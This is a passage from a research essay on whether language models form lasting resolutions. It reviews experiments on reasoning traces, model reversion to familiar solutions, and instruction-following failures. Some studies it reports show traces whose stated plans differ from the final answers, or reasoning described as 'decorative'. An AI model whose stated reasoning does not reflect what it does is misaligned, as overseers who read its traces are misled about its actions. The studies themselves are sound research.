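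A person can make a resolution their own even if the goal came from someone else. A man whose doctor tells him to stop smoking can resolve to stop, and the children in Mischel's experiments were following an adult's rules about cookies. The resolution is theirs because they adopted the goal and it guides them when nobody is repeating it. We can look for something similar in a model when a user asks for paragraphs instead of lists and the model plans to comply. We keep the plan, delete the request from the input, and generate the rest of the answer again. The plan has an effect of its own if the answer stays in paragraphs more often than it would without the request or the plan. If lists return at their usual rate, the plan was only a comment on the request.

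The four tests give the same results whether the resolution belongs to the model or to a character it is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model infers what sort of agent probably produced the text so far, and that this affects what it writes next much as a person's communicative intentions affect what they say. The plan might then work because writers who announce plain paragraphs usually go on to write them. Whose resolution it is could matter if we wanted to blame someone for the list. But the habit of writing lists and the habit of following requests both come from training, so we can't say that the list is what the model "really" wanted and the paragraphs were imposed on it.

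A model following someone else's instruction can form a resolution of its own, at least functionally. The instruction supplies the content, and the resolution, if there is one, is whatever the model forms in response. The remaining candidates for a resolution are therefore the written plan and any internal state that goes with it.

### Acting on reasoning written for another situation

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether models act on what they write. They used two Qwen models, with eight and nine billion weights, as agents that issued commands to a small file system. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone.

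The researchers made pairs of histories that were identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. The model wrote its reasoning for each version separately. The researchers then swapped the reasoning, so that the model facing the locked file was given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one.

Neither model moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the file was unlocked, the same reasoning led to 45 and 41 moves, respectively. With the reasoning held constant, changing the history made a difference in at most two pairs, even though the file's status was clear from the history.

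In a harder version, a background job switched the lock and reported only which file it had changed, so the model had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the counts were 7 and 12 out of 303. But Qwen3.5-9B also moved the *unlocked* file in only 12 pairs with its own reasoning, so a swap had few moves to redirect.

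When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the model's move changed in just one pair. When they replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's state, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. They conclude that the model's action appears to follow the instructions in its reasoning. This gives some support to counting the written plan as a resolution, because a resolution is an intention and not a belief. A model can be given the fact that a file is locked and still move the file, much as the meat-eater in Holton's example can be convinced that he should stop eating meat and never resolve to.

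The swapped reasoning came immediately before the command, so it settled what to do and guided the next step without having to persist. Other experiments in the same paper bear on persistence. In eight-turn episodes, reasoning afresh at each turn lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the old reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.5 points. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping the old reasoning helped more, cutting the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

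Old notes had a larger effect when the model didn't reason at the current step. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an event then locked it. The model moved the locked file in 31 of these cases with its notes in view and in 10 without them. A sentence written several turns earlier can affect an action even when the sentence is out of date. Most of these notes were about facts, but sentences with action words prevented more violations than sentences that only gave a lock's state, and the difference was clear in Qwen3.5-9B.

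None of this evidence comes from cases where the reasoning conflicted with a strong default, such as the habit of writing lists. It shows that a written plan can direct what a model does next, but a resolution needs more than that.

### Deleting steps that make no difference

A study from March 2026 seems to point the other way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had 16 models write out their reasoning on up to six kinds of task, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that changed it "necessity". Here are some of the results for judging whether a film review is positive and for school mathematics:

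| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters, as with several models on film reviews. In mathematics, writing out steps raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 94 percentage points, yet deleting any one step almost never changed the answer. They call this "scaffolding", and reserve "genuine reasoning" for cases where the reasoning improves accuracy and individual steps matter.

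Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But the o4-mini figures look odd. They also gave each model a single sentence of its reasoning and checked whether it reached the same answer as before. On film reviews, o4-mini matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time, while choosing between "positive" and "negative" at random would have matched about half the time. Perhaps o4-mini often gave no usable answer when its reasoning was altered, which would inflate its necessity figure too.

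The low figures don't show that the reasoning had no effect, either. If the reasoning contains two complete routes to the answer, deleting one sentence breaks at most one of them, and necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with k independent routes, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd thousand routes or more. But this gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so GPT-5.4 could have up to a thousand routes, and two would be enough to explain the low figure.

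The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced all of the reasoning, while Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence and left the rest, which often contains the same conclusion. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only a few sentences, they too found almost no effect. Deleting a sentence also leaves a gap that the model can fill from the question, whereas the replacement reasoning contains instructions to do something else. The studies also used different tasks and models, so it would help to try both interventions on the same ones.

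The cycling answer would be a good place to test this. We could first delete "I will answer in plain paragraphs" but keep the user's request. The format may well stay the same, because the request contains the same information. We could then delete every remark about format in the trace, and finally replace the plan with "I will answer in a bulleted list". If only the replacement changes the format, the plan can affect the answer even though the model doesn't need it. If none of these edits changes the format, the plan has no effect on it.

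### A state that outlasts the sentence

The remaining candidate is a state inside the network that forms when the model writes its plan and no longer depends on the sentence stating the plan. Since the weights stay fixed, this state would have to be in the key-value cache. In Li's experiment with cancelled orders, models stored a conclusion in the values of later tokens and used it without attending to the original fact. A plan might leave similar traces. We could test this by removing the stored keys and values for "I will answer in plain paragraphs", keeping those for everything after it, and checking whether the answer still tends towards prose.

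The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked for intentions of this kind. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains five marks of intention, drawing partly on Bratman. Intentions direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, involve commitment, and guide further planning. He then compares these marks with two kinds of internal state that researchers have found in language models.

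One example is the function vector. Given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model forms an internal state that leads it to produce opposites. When researchers copied this state into a run whose only prompt was the word "common", the model answered "rare". The other example comes from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude writes rhyming couplets. After a first line about someone grabbing a carrot, a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. This representation made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

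The "rabbit" state comes close to a silent plan, since it settles how the line will end and steers the steps leading there. But it only has to last for one line of verse, and Claude had no strong habit of ending the line some other way. Williams thinks that models do worst on commitment, which includes not reopening a question without good reason. Overall, he concludes in the abstract on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams* that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ways. Because a resolution needs commitment most of all, his view implies a fairly negative verdict on whether models have resolutions.

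Williams also distinguishes two senses in which a state can have the function of directing behaviour. It may simply have that effect, or it may exist *because* it has that effect, as hearts exist because they pump blood. The stricter sense might fit a state that reinforcement learning strengthened because it made models follow their instructions. It fits less well if the state arose while the model was only learning to predict other people's text. The distinction matters for whether a state was formed against an inclination, since a state could keep a model from writing lists by accident.

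Other philosophers disagree about what evidence would settle the matter. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that looking inside models for beliefs and intentions is too fragile on its own, and that the search should start from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural and internal evidence for an agent navigating a grid. Identifying a resolution seems to require both kinds of evidence. We can't tell from the answer's format alone whether a plan persisted or the model merely happened to write prose, and an internal state that never affects the format isn't a resolution to write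 in a particular format.

Some would reject the search for a resolution in a reasoning model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers the proposal that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them by mapping its internal states onto the world, and replies that this wouldn't show that the model does the mapping intentionally. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that the words mean anything. If so, "I will answer in plain paragraphs" isn't a statement of intent. The four tests can't refute this view because they concern what the sentence causes, not what it means. A state that passed all four would function as a resolution, but a sceptic could still decline to call it one.

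Holton's later account also requires a second intention to protect the first, so a model would need a state about another of its states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect when researchers insert a concept into their internal activity, and have some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they have read. These abilities fall far short of an intention about an intention. But if Liberman is right that the second intention adds no protection, its absence matters less than whether the plan persists.

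### Training to backtrack

Reasoning models' training favours abandoning a bad approach halfway, which is useful in mathematics. But this habit also makes them ready to reconsider at any time, and a resolution is supposed to hold that readiness back. The habit therefore counts against any candidate for a resolution in these models.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, define backtracking as abandoning the current approach to explore another. They studied smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. GPT-4o labelled the passages in 500 reasoning traces where this happened, and the researchers looked at the residual stream during each passage and at the token just before it. For each layer they computed

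u = (average internal state in backtracking passages) − (average internal state over all the traces)

They then chose the layer where adding u would most affect the next token, leaving out early layers that mostly reflect the words themselves. On 50 new tasks, adding u made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

Researchers can therefore make the model more or less likely to change course without changing the problem or the plan. This suggests another experiment on the cycling answer. If subtracting u made lists less common, the model may have been reverting to them because it reconsidered the format. If lists stayed as common as before, the plan had more likely just lost its influence. However, the vector comes from traces about puzzles and logic, so it may have little to do with decisions about format.

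One word is often enough to start the backtracking. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, forced similar models to begin their traces with particular words. The models consistently went back over their steps, wrote much longer traces and did better on mathematics tests when they began with "Okay" or "Alright", but tended to go straight through when they began with "To".

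Without intervention, the models often chose a poor approach. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, where the usual arithmetic gives the wrong answer, they mostly reasoned without backtracking, and making them backtrack improved performance by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of a country, they tended to reason at length, which made their performance worse. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because training examples show which approach someone took but not why. Holton holds that a person should reopen a resolution if, for example, her reasons for it no longer hold, but an opening "Okay" gives no information about whether a model's reasons still hold.

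### Restating a plan and reopening it

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that R1 usually restates the problem, works out a provisional answer, and then reconsiders it in a series of cycles before committing to an answer. They used GPT-4o, with manual checks, to label these stages in 400 traces. In many of the later cycles, R1 returned to an assumption it had already checked. They call this rumination, and it became more common as mathematics problems got harder. Traces that exceeded a certain length, which varied by problem, were also less accurate.

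In one example, R1 had to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table so that three friends sit together. It soon reached the correct answer, 720, but questioned whether that was all. It then tried fixing one friend's seat and got 240. In its thirteenth cycle it got 240 again and raised the question of which number was right. By the twentieth it had reached 480, and 720 had become one option among several.

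A much easier problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 found the answer, three, then checked several times whether "half that much" might mean something else, and got three each time. It was still reconsidering, because each check raised a real question about the interpretation, even though the answer didn't change.

In the cycling trace, a model would be rehearsing its plan, in Holton's sense, if it wrote, "The user wants no bullet points, so gloves go in the next paragraph," because this restates the plan and uses it. If it wrote, "Wait, would a list be clearer here?", it would be reopening the plan, even if it decided on paragraphs again. The word "wait" is not a reliable sign of reopening, since a model could also write, "Wait, I said no lists," and carry on in prose.

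A better way to tell restating a plan from reopening it is to stop the model right after the sentence in question and sample many continuations. If the model has reopened the plan, some continuations should argue for a list, and more should end in one than would have without the sentence. If it has only restated the plan, lists should be no more common. The difference is a matter of degree, as Holton says it is for people. Even a reminder might backfire by mentioning the thing to avoid, as may have happened when Teker and colleagues told a model to ignore the written word.

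### Sticking to an answer, and giving it up

Models reopen some decisions more easily than others. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that other model was, and asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

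Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When it received advice that disagreed with its first answer, it changed 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% of the time with it hidden. It never changed its answer when the answer was visible and it received no advice for or against it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

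The models weren't simply copying. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers is even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model then gave a different answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own answer.

Opposing advice still had too much influence. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with what Bayes' theorem recommends. If a model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence should be

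c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

A model that is 80% confident in an answer should drop to about 63%, and keep the answer, when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect. When its first answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, after adjustment for the increase in confidence from seeing the answer.

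The experiment tested an answer about latitude, which is a belief rather than a plan, against advice rather than a trained default. Replacing the answer with "xx" also removed anything the model had stored while reading it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of an internal state. Still, this result is the closest of these to a test of resistance, and we could adapt the experiment to the cycling answer. We would show or hide "I will answer in plain paragraphs" just before the answer begins, and in some runs add a remark that lists are easier to read. If the visible plan made lists rarer but the remark brought them back, the plan would be resisting the default but easily overturned by argument.

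## Experiments on models that grasp an instruction and then revert

When a model's answer breaks an instruction, the model may have misread the instruction, registered it without ever planning to follow it, or planned to follow it and then dropped the plan. Most benchmarks check only the answer, and the answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A study from May 2025 tried to separate them by using well-known problems with one condition changed.

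### Infertile rabbits

In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the solver works out how many pairs of rabbits there will be if a pair breeds every month and their offspring breed in turn. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without a long reasoning trace gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed that answer as trivial, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary, and produced the usual Fibonacci growth.

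Their data set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 altered problems. Eighty are puzzles based on ten familiar ideas, such as measuring out three gallons with several jugs, one of which now holds exactly three gallons. The other 84 are competition mathematics problems, 34 from AIME and 50 from MATH500, each with a new condition that changes the answer. GPT-4o-mini proposed 1,100 variants of the mathematics problems, o4-mini filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the remainder. In these problems, the trained default is a method of solution, and the altered condition is the instruction that conflicts with it.

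### Counting only the runs that registered the change

Jang and colleagues wanted to leave out runs in which the model had simply misread the problem. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each trace with the correct solution and judge whether the model had taken in the altered condition. Their main score, p-pass@1, is the accuracy among the runs that passed this check:

p-pass@1 = Σ_k c_k p_k / Σ_k p_k

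Here c_k is 1 if run k ends in the right answer, and p_k is 1 if the judge found that the run registered the condition. If 80 of 100 runs registered it and 32 of those 80 ended correctly, the score is 40%, regardless of how the other 20 ended.

The check matters because a model can't revert from a condition it never registered. A run that passes the check and then solves the original problem is a reversion, but usually not a dropped plan, because a statement like "these rabbits are infertile" describes the problem rather than what the model will do.

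The check was also rather loose, because the judge had to accept a trace if any part of its opening resembled any step of the correct solution. This works fairly well for the puzzles, whose solutions tend to begin by stating the altered condition, but in mathematics a trace might pass on the strength of a routine line of algebra.

The check may also favour models without long traces. Such a model may well finish within 15 paragraphs, so the judge sees the whole solution. Correct solutions will then nearly always pass, while many wrong ones will fail and drop out of the calculation, which raises the score. For a reasoning model, the judge sees only the beginning of the trace. It is therefore safer to look at accuracy over all runs as well.

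### Models with and without long reasoning

Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, its counterpart trained for long reasoning, using 16 runs per problem. Qwen2.5 had the higher p-pass@1 on the AIME variants (59.1% against 49.2%) and the MATH500 variants (56.0% against 47.6%), though the margins of error overlap. On the puzzles, their p-pass@1 scores were about equal (40.9% for Qwen2.5 and 39.1% for QwQ). QwQ was right in more of the puzzle runs overall (38.4% against 30.2%) because it registered the condition in 98% of them, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5.

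So this pair is weak evidence that training for long reasoning makes a model more likely to revert, but better evidence that reversion is common. QwQ registered the altered condition and still answered incorrectly in about 59% of its puzzle runs.

The table gives p-pass@1 for seven pairs of models, then accuracy over all puzzle runs. In each cell, the first figure is without long reasoning and the second is with it.

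| Models | AIME variants | MATH500 variants | Puzzles | Puzzles, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B | 59%, 49% | 56%, 48% | 41%, 39% | 30%, 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 45%, 33% | 51%, 35% | 74%, 38% | 68%, 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 46%, 24% | 55%, 27% | 74%, 38% | 65%, 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 55%, 49% | 61%, 49% | 66%, 52% | 54%, 51% |
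| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 59%, 50% | 57%, 56% | 70%, 69% | 66%, 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 58%, 57% | 42%, 40% | 80%, 66% | 73%, 53% |
| ChatGPT-4o, o4-mini | 38%, 31% | 43%, 39% | 64%, 56% | 59%, 30% |

The Qwen3 comparisons are cleaner than the QwQ comparison because the same model runs with thinking switched on or off. Switching thinking on cut accuracy on the puzzles by almost half, whichever way we count the runs, so the loose check can't explain the result. But thinking made hardly any difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the puzzles, so a long trace doesn't always lead to reversion. More reasoning can even help. The mathematics figures for o4-mini come from its lowest effort setting, and its score on the MATH500 variants rose from 39% at that setting to 53% at the highest.

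A more basic problem with the mathematics is that three of the six sample problems Jang and colleagues print have faulty reference answers. One asks for all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and gives x = 3 or x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives a minimum of 1/36, though 1/84 is possible, and a third asks for the minimum of a sum that has none. A model that correctly answered x = 3 would be marked wrong, so these errors may penalise careful reasoning. I would therefore rely mainly on the puzzles, whose reference answers (such as "fill the 3-gallon jug") are much harder to get wrong.

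### When the familiar solution takes over

Jang and colleagues also looked at where in a trace the familiar solution appears. They converted each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for the worked solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

C = (1/p) Σ_i 1[cos(r_i, r_orig) > cos(r_i, r_mod)]

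Here p is the number of paragraphs, r_i is the embedding of paragraph i, and r_orig and r_mod are the embeddings of the two solutions. Cos measures how close two embeddings are, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A 30-paragraph trace with 12 paragraphs closer to the original solution has a ratio of 40%.

Contamination of up to about 40% made little difference to p-pass@1, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that. In reasoning models' traces that ended in a wrong answer, contamination also rose from one stretch to the next. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

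This is the study's most direct evidence of a conflict that develops over time, in which the model acknowledges the condition early in its trace and the familiar method gradually takes over. It doesn't show why this happens, because a trace heading for the original problem's answer will resemble the original solution whatever the cause. The measure may also count as contamination a paragraph that mentions the familiar solution only to reject it, which could partly explain why moderate contamination did no harm.

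### Reinterpreting a condition, distrusting it, or leaving it out

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the contaminated traces. The first is interpretation overload, in which the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may settle on one that turns the problem back into the familiar one, as it did with the rabbits.

Jang and colleagues call the second pattern input distrust. One puzzle stated explicitly that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Users do make typos, and the researchers accept that this behaviour is not wrong in itself.

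The third is partial instruction attention, in which the model uses some of the conditions but not others. In a likely example, a problem specified that z was a positive real number, but models assumed it was a complex number of modulus 4. When a model calls a condition a typo, its trace contains a reason for departing from it, however poor, but the trace may contain no such reason when the model skips a condition.

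They then told Qwen3-32B in a hint that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. They tested three versions of the hint, based on the three patterns. The best one raised p-pass@1 from 33% to 45% on the AIME variants and from 35% to 47% on the MATH500 variants, without lowering scores on the original problems. The other two helped less. Even with the best hint, more than half of the runs in which the model had registered the condition ended in a wrong answer.

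Cutting the trace off after 2,000 tokens and forcing an answer worked slightly better, with scores of 54% and 51%. This fits the finding that contamination grows along the trace. But it is hardly a practical remedy, because it also lowered Qwen3's score on the original AIME problems from 75% to 31%.

### Instructions about the trace itself

The conditions in ReasoningTrap are part of a problem. *ReasonIF* (October 2025) instead gave models explicit instructions about how to write their reasoning. It paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one of six instructions:

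- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a set disclaimer
- use JSON, a structured data format
- write only in capitals
- use no commas

Six open-weight models followed instructions about their reasoning in 15.6% of traces on average, compared with 57.3% when the instructions applied to reasoning in the main response. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied in 25% of its traces and 78.7% of its responses. No model produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. Compliance was highest for the language instruction, which DeepSeek-R1 followed every time.

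Models complied less on harder questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance across five question sources averaged 0.78, but each correlation rests on only five points. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.10 after adjustment for trace length.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to tell the model when its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again. This raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, though every model remained below 45%. The gain was largest for word limits. *ReasonIF* suggests this is because models often write less on the second attempt anyway.

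The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B on 238 reasoning traces rewritten to follow their instructions. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The ability to follow such instructions therefore depends at least partly on training.

*ReasonIF* is evidence that models fail to comply, not that they drop plans to comply. In its example of a five-word limit, DeepSeek-R1's trace opens with a sentence that mentions the limit and exceeds it. The model has registered the instruction, so this is a reversion, but it never wrote that it would obey. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that most failures of this kind in more recent open-weight models start with the first token of the trace, before the model could have written a plan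 to comply.

### A plan to avoid commas

In other studies, the instructions are about the answer, as in the cycling example. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with and without reasoning on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several conditions.

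On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when told to think step by step first. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. But most of these models were not reasoning models, and the average harm was slight for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with rules about particular characters or words. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with an exact phrase giving a phone number, with nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it noted in its trace that the number had to be the very last text, and it left out the full stop. The written plan seems to have overcome a strong default, although a single pair of runs can't rule out chance.

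Reasoning did harm when a model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one. The example of neglect at first seems to match the cycling answer exactly. The prompt is a request for a hotel advertisement with no commas, with an instruction to repeat the request before answering. Claude writes in its trace that it should avoid commas, but its answer contains one.

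The comma, however, was in the instruction to repeat the request, which Claude unnecessarily copied along with the request itself. Claude left commas out of the advertisement as planned, even where English calls for them, as in "Filter by amenities location and ratings". So the failure came from a clash between two instructions, not from a return to habit. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of interference from cases where a reasoning model overlooks an instruction. Its prompting method reduced violations by 39%.

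In another example, Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas, but the run counts as a failure because the trace contains commas. If that happened often, part of the measured harm comes from the scoring.

The clearest example of a dropped plan in *When Thinking Fails* is in a run that counted as a success. The task was to name a fashion company. In its trace, Claude considers five names, says "Cipher" works well and gives four reasons, but its answer proposes "Thread". Both names satisfy the prompt, so a program that checks rules would not detect the switch. This is a diachronic conflict, but nothing suggests that "Thread" was a trained default.

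### Attention, length and training

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the models' attention went to the words that state the rules. In two small models, this attention was usually lower during the answer if the model had reasoned first, and it dropped more on prompts where reasoning had hurt performance. Any longer text dilutes attention, so the difference between prompts where reasoning hurt and those where it didn't is more informative than the drop itself.

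*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) suggests instead that too much attention to constraints may interfere with reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because the failures in this paper include wrong reasoning as well as broken rules about the output. A model could break a rule because it pays too little attention to it, or do the task badly because it pays too much.

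Li and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how long models reasoned and how well they followed instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did find one in mathematics. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three rules, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, to each of 420 problems. The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every rule in 50.7% of its answers.

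Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as traces got longer in all three models they examined for length. Harder problems also produce longer traces, so they lengthened some traces directly. Each time a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait". Compliance fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight. But "Wait" also invites the model to change course, so this experiment altered more than the distance between the rule and the answer.

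They then repeated the rules at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This suggests that the distance between the rules and the answer is part of the problem, though the repetition itself may also have helped.

MathIF provides the most direct evidence about training, because Fu and colleagues trained models themselves. They had four Qwen2.5 models imitate long reasoning traces, trained them by reinforcement learning, or did both. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

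| Training | Obeyed every rule | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models started at 10% or less and lost at most about two points (nine of 420 problems), so the table shows the strongest case rather than a typical one. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues limited the length of a small model's outputs during reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed every rule 19.0% of the time and solved 28.7% of the mathematics problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it followed every rule less often (14.3%) but solved more problems (39.8%).

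All these results show only non-compliance. The scores depend on the answers, so a model that planned to obey and then didn't gets the same score as one that ignored the rule from the start.

### Newer tests

Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now well behind the best available, but newer ones still had trouble with altered problems in June 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles and removed the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

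Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the real ones. Models also did worse on an altered riddle when they had memorised more of the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least affected.

None of the models had its thinking mode on, and the prompt asked for just an answer and a one-sentence explanation. There was no trace in which a model could note the change, or form a plan and then drop it. A familiar problem can evidently cause errors without long reasoning, so long traces are less likely to be the root cause of the errors in ReasoningTrap. They may still make those errors worse, as they seem to in Qwen3.

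*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) comes closer to measuring dropped plans. The experiment tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. Thinking lowered the pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse.

Thinking generally helped models follow rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a total word count. It made them worse at following rules about exact form, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, even though their overall scores stayed the same or improved with thinking.

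Much of the harm seems to come from longer answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. Thinking lowered the Qwen3 models' scores on rules about exact form by 8.5 points, but by only about two points among pairs of answers of similar length.

Senthil Kumar also used a model trained to rank search results to score how closely any passage in a trace matched the rule. For the counting and coordination rules, a close match hardly predicted success (the correlation was about 0.02). The average match was highest in the 39 cases where the model obeyed the rule with thinking off but broke it with thinking on. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, in which the trace addresses the rule but the answer doesn't follow it.

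The execution gap is probably the best evidence here that models drop plans, but it is indirect. The score can show that a passage is about a word count, but not that the model has decided to keep to one. A trace may also contain more about a rule because the rule is hard to follow in that case.

Some of the failures may begin before the trace does. Senthil Kumar used activation patching to copy internal values from a reading of the prompt with thinking off into one with thinking on. In 52% of the cases where turning thinking on had made the model break a rule about exact form, at least one replacement made it obey again. In those cases, how the model read the prompt was enough to determine whether it obeyed, so no plan had to fail later.

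*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) reports a test of 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time. GPT-5.5 did best, but it obeyed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six rules, and 12 of the other models reached it at three or fewer. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so each extra rule mostly added another chance to fail.

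Vasileva compares how often models fully obeyed a rule with the partial credit they earned, and interprets a large gap as a sign that a model understood the rule but couldn't keep following it. The gap was 49 points for avoiding a given letter and 2 points for including required words. But partial credit is weak evidence of understanding, because a text that ignores the ban may still contain few instances of the letter. For the letter ban, 71% of violations came in the first fifth of the response, which looks more like failing to follow the rule from the start than following it and then stopping.

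Vasileva also had three of the models write a plan before answering, and compared the results with those from prompts of the same length that asked for no plan. The plan made almost no difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with one, falling below half at seven rules instead of eight. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 wrote the plan every time. The models may have departed from their plans, or the plans may have only restated the rules without helping with the hard part, such as keeping count. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to compare each plan with its answer and count how often they disagree.

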